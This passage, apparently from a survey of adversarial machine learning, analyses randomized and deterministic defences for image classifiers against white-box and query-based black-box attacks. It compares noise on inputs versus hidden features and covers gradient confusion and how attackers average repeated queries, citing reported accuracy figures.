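Voting needs many more draws when a perturbation fools close to half of them. If an attacker has found a perturbation that fools 45% of draws, a vote over 101 draws is still wrong about 16% of the time, and fifty attempts will almost certainly include a success. A vote over 1,001 draws lowers the chance of success in fifty attempts to about 4%, but takes a thousand times the computation of a single run. If the perturbation fools more than half of the draws and they agree on the wrong label, voting makes errors more frequent, as it seems to have done for Random Self-Ensemble under the strongest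 attacks. Voting removes the chance variation that could help either the attacker or the defender, which leaves the averaged classifier as a fixed target for EOT.

A solution that needs less computation is to reuse one set of draws for every image, as Lucas and colleagues did for their comparison. An attacker then gains nothing by submitting the same image repeatedly, even if each prediction uses a single run. They claim that this is guaranteed to be at least as good as drawing fresh noise for every image, but their inequality holds only on average over the choice of draw. Take an image that the network classifies correctly in 90% of draws. With fresh noise, it has a 0.5% chance of being classified correctly in all of fifty attempts. With a fixed draw, it has a 90% chance of being classified correctly every time and a 10% chance of being misclassified every time. An attacker who needs one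 particular image to get through is worse off against the fixed draw, while one who can use any image can look for those that the fixed draw always gets wrong.

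## Attackers who see only the model's answers

Companies that offer image classifiers online usually keep the networks on their own servers, so attackers can only submit images and study the answers. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that noise too weak to stop white-box attacks is still effective against attackers who rely on these queries.

### Comparing two answers

A score-based attack tracks the true label's lead over the runner-up. At each step, the attacker submits the current image and a slightly changed copy, and compares the two leads. Square, a random search, keeps the change if the lead has shrunk. NES, which estimates gradients, makes many random changes $u$ of size $\tau$ and averages

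$$\frac{L(x+\tau u)-L(x)}{\tau}\,u,$$

where $L$ is the lead. Changes that alter the lead a lot count for more, so the average points roughly along the gradient, and the attacker can then take steps as in PGD.

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. It looks for the direction in which the image must move least before the label changes. RayS, one such attack, tests each new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label stays the same, RayS drops the direction after that single query. If the label changes, RayS uses a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

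Both kinds of attack depend on small differences. Suppose the true label leads by 2, and a useful change to the input would reduce the lead to 1.95. The defender adds noise to the lead with a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise won't change the label, because that would take a shift of 20 standard deviations. But the attacker compares two answers with independent noise, so the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times0.1\approx0.14$, which is larger than the true difference of 0.05. The attacker therefore discards the useful change 36% of the time, and keeps a change that raises the lead by 0.05 just as often.

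Near the decision boundary, the top class's lead is small enough for the noise to change the label as well. Decision-based attacks make most of their queries there, so the noise can also disrupt them.

### Noise on the hidden features

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024) add fresh Gaussian noise to the output of a chosen hidden layer each time a trained network runs. They derive the probability that this noise misleads a random search.

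Let $G_x$ be the length of the lead's gradient with respect to the image, and $G_h$ its length with respect to the noisy features. If the attacker's random change has a standard deviation of $\tau$ per pixel, it moves the lead by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\tau G_x$. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per feature, drawn separately for the two answers, adds an error with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma G_h$. The attacker draws the wrong conclusion when the error has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger. For two independent normal variables, the probability of this is

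$$P(\text{wrong})\approx\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma\,G_h}{\tau\,G_x}\right).$$

If the error and the true difference are typically the same size, the attacker is wrong 25% of the time. This rises to 40% if the error is three times as large, and to 47% if it is ten times as large. The attacker's error rate cannot exceed 50%, so beyond some point more noise lowers clean accuracy but hardly hinders the attacker any further.

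The formula treats the network as linear over such small changes. In that case, the noise leaves the average scores unchanged, so the averaged network has the same adversarial examples as the original, though the noise makes them harder to find.

### Which layer to use

At a fixed noise level $\sigma$, the formula favours layers with a large $G_h$. But the noise typically moves the lead by about $\sigma G_h$, which determines both the protection and the loss of clean accuracy, and a defender could get the same $\sigma G_h$ at another layer by changing $\sigma$. The choice of layer still matters because $G_h$ varies from image to image.

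Suppose one image has a lead of 1 and another a lead of 4. Noise added at one layer shifts both leads with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the network mislabels the first image 2.3% of the time and the second almost never. Noise added at another layer shifts the first lead with the same standard deviation, but the second with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second layer is the better choice because anyone attacking the second image faces three times as much noise, while the network still mislabels that image only 0.4% of the time.

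Nguyen and colleagues found that the deeper layers of VGG19 had this advantage over the input. In the same network, $G_h/G_x$ also rose as an image moved towards an adversarial example, so the attacker's comparisons become less reliable as the attack proceeds. The ratio hardly rose in ResNet50 or in DeiT, a vision transformer.

They conclude that noise works consistently better in deeper layers, and in their main experiments they add it only to the penultimate layers. Their comparison of layers supports that conclusion for only one of two networks. They set the noise at each layer to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points, then ran the Square attack with 1,000 queries per image. Under attack, ViT, another vision transformer, kept 67.5% accuracy with noise at layer 1 and 78.0% at layer 11. VGG19 kept 41.0% at layer 1, 68.9% at layer 8, and only 55.9% at layer 15.

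### Why an unprepared network tolerates this noise

Random Self-Ensemble's noise reduced accuracy from 92% to about 20% on a VGG-16 that had not been trained with it, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' noise lowers accuracy by one to four percentage points. The loss is small partly because they choose the noise level according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Such weak noise is still useful because it only has to outweigh the effect of one small change to the image, not the top class's whole lead over the other classes.

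Weak noise also causes much less of the upward shift at ReLUs. The shift of a unit at zero is proportional to the noise, and weaker noise shifts fewer units, since only those close to zero move noticeably. If the units' values are spread evenly around zero, the total shift is proportional to $\sigma^2$. A tenth of the noise then causes a hundredth of the shift, but still a tenth of the random variation that misleads attackers. Random Self-Ensemble adds noise before every convolution, so its shifts build up from layer to layer, while noise added near the end of a network passes through few layers.

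Nguyen and colleagues checked this on VGG19 by classifying each CIFAR-10 image under 40 draws of the noise. Average accuracy fell only from 96.28% to 95.91%, and the network labelled 93.95% of the images correctly under all 40 draws.

Training with the noise lets a defender use more of it, because the network then loses less accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to the image at each query and fine-tune the network on noisy images. For noise on the image, $G_h$ and $G_x$ are the same and cancel in the formula, leaving only $\sigma/\tau$, so fine-tuning doesn't make a given amount of noise any more confusing to the attacker.

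Adversarial training seems to help feature noise more directly. Under the Square attack with 1,000 queries, a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 kept 32.5% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with feature noise alone, and 77.8% with both. Going by the formula, this may be because adversarial training makes the lead less sensitive to the image, which lowers $G_x$, so the same feature noise outweighs the attacker's changes by more.

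### Noise on the input compared with noise on the features

Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. The bound grows in proportion to $(\sigma/\tau+0.71)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the defender's noise and $\tau$ is the size of the attacker's own changes. Noise as large as those changes raises the bound about sixfold, and noise twice as large raises it about fifteenfold. Because this is only an upper bound, attackers may need fewer queries. When $\sigma$ and $\tau$ were both 0.01, the gradient-estimating attack NES still succeeded on almost every image.

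Attackers can also make larger changes, so that each one has more effect relative to the noise. This works only up to a point, because a large change gives little information about the gradient at the image itself. In Qin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared adding noise to the input with adding it to the features, at nearly equal clean accuracy. They tested ResNet50, VGG19, DeiT and ViT on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries per image, with noise that lowers clean accuracy by about two points. Each cell gives the result for input noise first, then for feature noise.

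| Network | Square | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48.8% / 52.8% | 85.4% / 86.2% | 26.0% / 30.6% |
| VGG19 | 27.1% / 58.4% | 58.0% / 77.9% | 21.8% / 42.4% |
| DeiT | 67.6% / 67.9% | 90.0% / 88.3% | 39.2% / 43.4% |
| ViT | 61.2% / 62.7% | 87.0% / 85.6% | 33.3% / 40.7% |

Without noise, all four networks kept at most 0.3% accuracy under Square and SignHunter, and either kind of noise raised this greatly. Feature noise protected VGG19 much better than the other kind did. For the other networks its advantage was mostly small, and under NES it did slightly worse on both transformers. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. On ImageNet, where the two kinds of noise reduced clean accuracy by similar amounts, feature noise did better by 1.7 to 4.4 points under Square but worse under NES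 for three of the four networks.

Tests in *Random Logit Scaling* do not reproduce the large advantage for VGG. On a VGG-16, feature noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and input noise by only 0.5, yet Square's success rate was nearly the same, at 54.4% with feature noise and 55.1% with input noise. The networks and noise settings differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues, and the best place to add noise clearly depends on such details.

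Noise was less reliable against attackers who used only the model's predicted labels. The RayS attack reduced VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.1% when noise was added to the input and 15.4% when it was added to the features. Under SignFlip, another label-only attack, accuracy was 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise. The RayS figures matter more because a defender can't choose which attack to face.

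These results also depend on a scoring rule that favours the defender. An attack counts as successful only if the altered image fools the network in most of nine extra runs. When Nguyen and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a success, the accuracy of the ImageNet ViT with feature noise fell from 60.2% to 44.8% under the Square attack.

### Repeating each query

An attacker can submit each image $k$ times and average the scores. If the answers are independent, averaging divides the noise's variance by $k$ and its standard deviation by $\sqrt k$, as with gradients. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many queries. In the example with a difference of 0.05, the attacker needs 22 answers for each of the two images to be right 95% of the time, or 87 if the defender doubles the noise. A defender who averages several runs before answering, as Random Self-Ensemble does, reduces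 the number of queries the attacker needs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested such an attacker on CIFAR-10. The table gives VGG19's accuracy under Square.

| Queries per image | Repeats of each query | Noise on the input | Noise on the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 30.6% | 61.0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30.2% | 46.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2% | 23.1% |

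Without repeats, increasing the number of queries tenfold to 10,000 barely helped the attacker. The same number did far more damage when the attacker used repeated queries to average the model's answers. Repeating each query ten times leaves a tenth as many steps, but each step is more likely to be right. For ResNet50, the figures in the last row would be 13.3% and 21.1%, so feature noise keeps an advantage there too, though a smaller one.

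Repeating queries made the NES attack weaker. With 10,000 queries, VGG19 with feature noise kept 77.9% accuracy against ordinary NES and 86.0% when the attacker repeated each query ten times. NES already averages across 60 random changes at each step, so the attacker does better to use queries on new changes than on repeats.

The averaging tests in *Random Logit Scaling* allow the attacker 1,000 steps, regardless of how many times it repeats each query. Repeating each query ten times raised the Square attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 with feature noise from 58.9% to 71.6%. With input noise, the rate rose from 56.8% to 82.7% at the weaker of two noise levels and from 57.0% to 74.2% at the stronger. The stronger input noise protected the model almost as well as the feature noise, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the feature noise.

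### Gradient confusion

Averaging gains nothing if the answer never varies. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, therefore replace noise with a deliberate, repeatable distortion of the scores. Let $f$ be the true label's lead in probability, and $\tilde f$ the lead that the attacker sees. Their defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$ that minimise

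$$\big\langle\nabla_xf,\;\nabla_x\tilde f\,\big\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p-\tilde p\|_1\le0.5.$$

The inner product is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the visible scores would go the wrong way. For each query, the defence does the following:

1. Run the network, and compute how the true lead depends on the pixels and how the logits depend on the pixels.
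2. From these, work out how the visible lead should depend on the logits in order to mislead the attacker most.
3. Search numerically for probabilities, within the permitted distortion, that come closest to this.
4. If a different label now has the highest probability, adjust the two so that the original label is on top again.

Clean accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, and the network needs no retraining. On ImageNet, the defence saves time by altering only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities.

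The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 12.75/255. The Bandit attack estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), an earlier deterministic defence, makes the loss visible to the attacker rise and fall like a wave as the true loss changes.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square | SignHunter | Bandit |
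|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 1 point | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Gradient confusion was the best defence against two of the three attacks. On an ImageNet ViT, AAA did better than gradient confusion: the Square attack succeeded on 26.7% of images with AAA and 33.8% with gradient confusion. Javeri and colleagues list feature noise among their baselines but give no results for it.

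The defence turns the attacker's direction only partly away from the true one, although its objective might suggest a full reversal, because the calculation in step 2 leaves out the defence's effect on the scores of neighbouring images. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, the visible gradient was on average 25° to 28° away from the true one. A step that is 28° off still makes 88% of the progress of a perfectly aimed one, and by Javeri and colleagues' theorem, that angle makes a random search err in only about 16% of comparisons. These effects seem too small to explain the drop in Square's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence, so the search probably either succeeded almost at once or got stuck at a misleading score.

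The tests against attackers who know about the defence are not very informative. Against gradient confusion on the ImageNet ViT, plain Square succeeded on 33.8% of images. Its success rate fell to 24.0% when it averaged ten answers, and to 30.1% when it reversed direction each time it got stuck. Averaging could only waste queries, because all ten answers were identical. The strongest adapted attack on random logit scaling succeeded on 36.2%, about two points more than plain Square against gradient confusion.

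Gradient confusion never changes a label, so it offers no protection against attackers who use only labels. AAA almost never changes labels either, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the RayS attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG19 with AAA to 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

The defence also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. On ImageNet, it changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, enough to turn a 90% to 10% prediction into 61% to 39%. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, presumably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the search. Random logit scaling changed them by 0.33 on average, and input noise by 0.11. Javeri and colleagues report about 15% extra running time, which is surprisingly low, since computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as running the network once.

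### When the extra queries matter

Noise is an obstacle to attackers when queries are strictly limited. In the VGG19 table, with noise on the features, the best attack left 46.7% of images correctly classified after 1,000 queries per image and 23.1% after 10,000. A limit per account is weaker because an attacker can open several accounts.

*CREDIT* (2026) argues that repeating queries is inefficient under a fixed query limit, because an attacker who submits each input $m$ times can try only $1/m$ as many different inputs. The argument concerns attackers who want to copy a model and so need its answers on many different inputs. An attacker looking for one adversarial example needs reliable comparisons between slightly altered versions of one image, and the Square attack did better with repeated queries even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

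Query fees matter when the attacker needs many adversarial examples. At a tenth of a cent per query, an example that takes 10,000 queries to find costs $10. Paying that for each image might deter someone who wants to get thousands of spam images past a filter, but not someone who needs to fool a face recognition system once.

Detecting repeated queries may be the most useful addition to noise, because an attacker who averages out the noise sends many copies of the same image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest blocking repeatedly submitted inputs. An attacker can evade exact matching by slightly changing one pixel in each copy, so the defender must also look for similar images. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also leave long gaps between queries, which forces the defender to store and search a long history.

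A defender might instead give the same answer every time the same image is submitted. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a model, makes the distortion depend only on the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. However, if the distortion causes the model to mislabel an image, the model will mislabel that image every time.

Reusing one random draw works less well for noise, although it still prevents an attacker from getting a lucky answer by repeating a query. If the defender derives the noise from the exact pixels, slightly altering one pixel produces new noise, and the attacker can average over many such copies. If the defender uses the same noise for every image, the network becomes deterministic, and each comparison shows the true difference between two of its scores, without the uncertainty that made comparisons unreliable.
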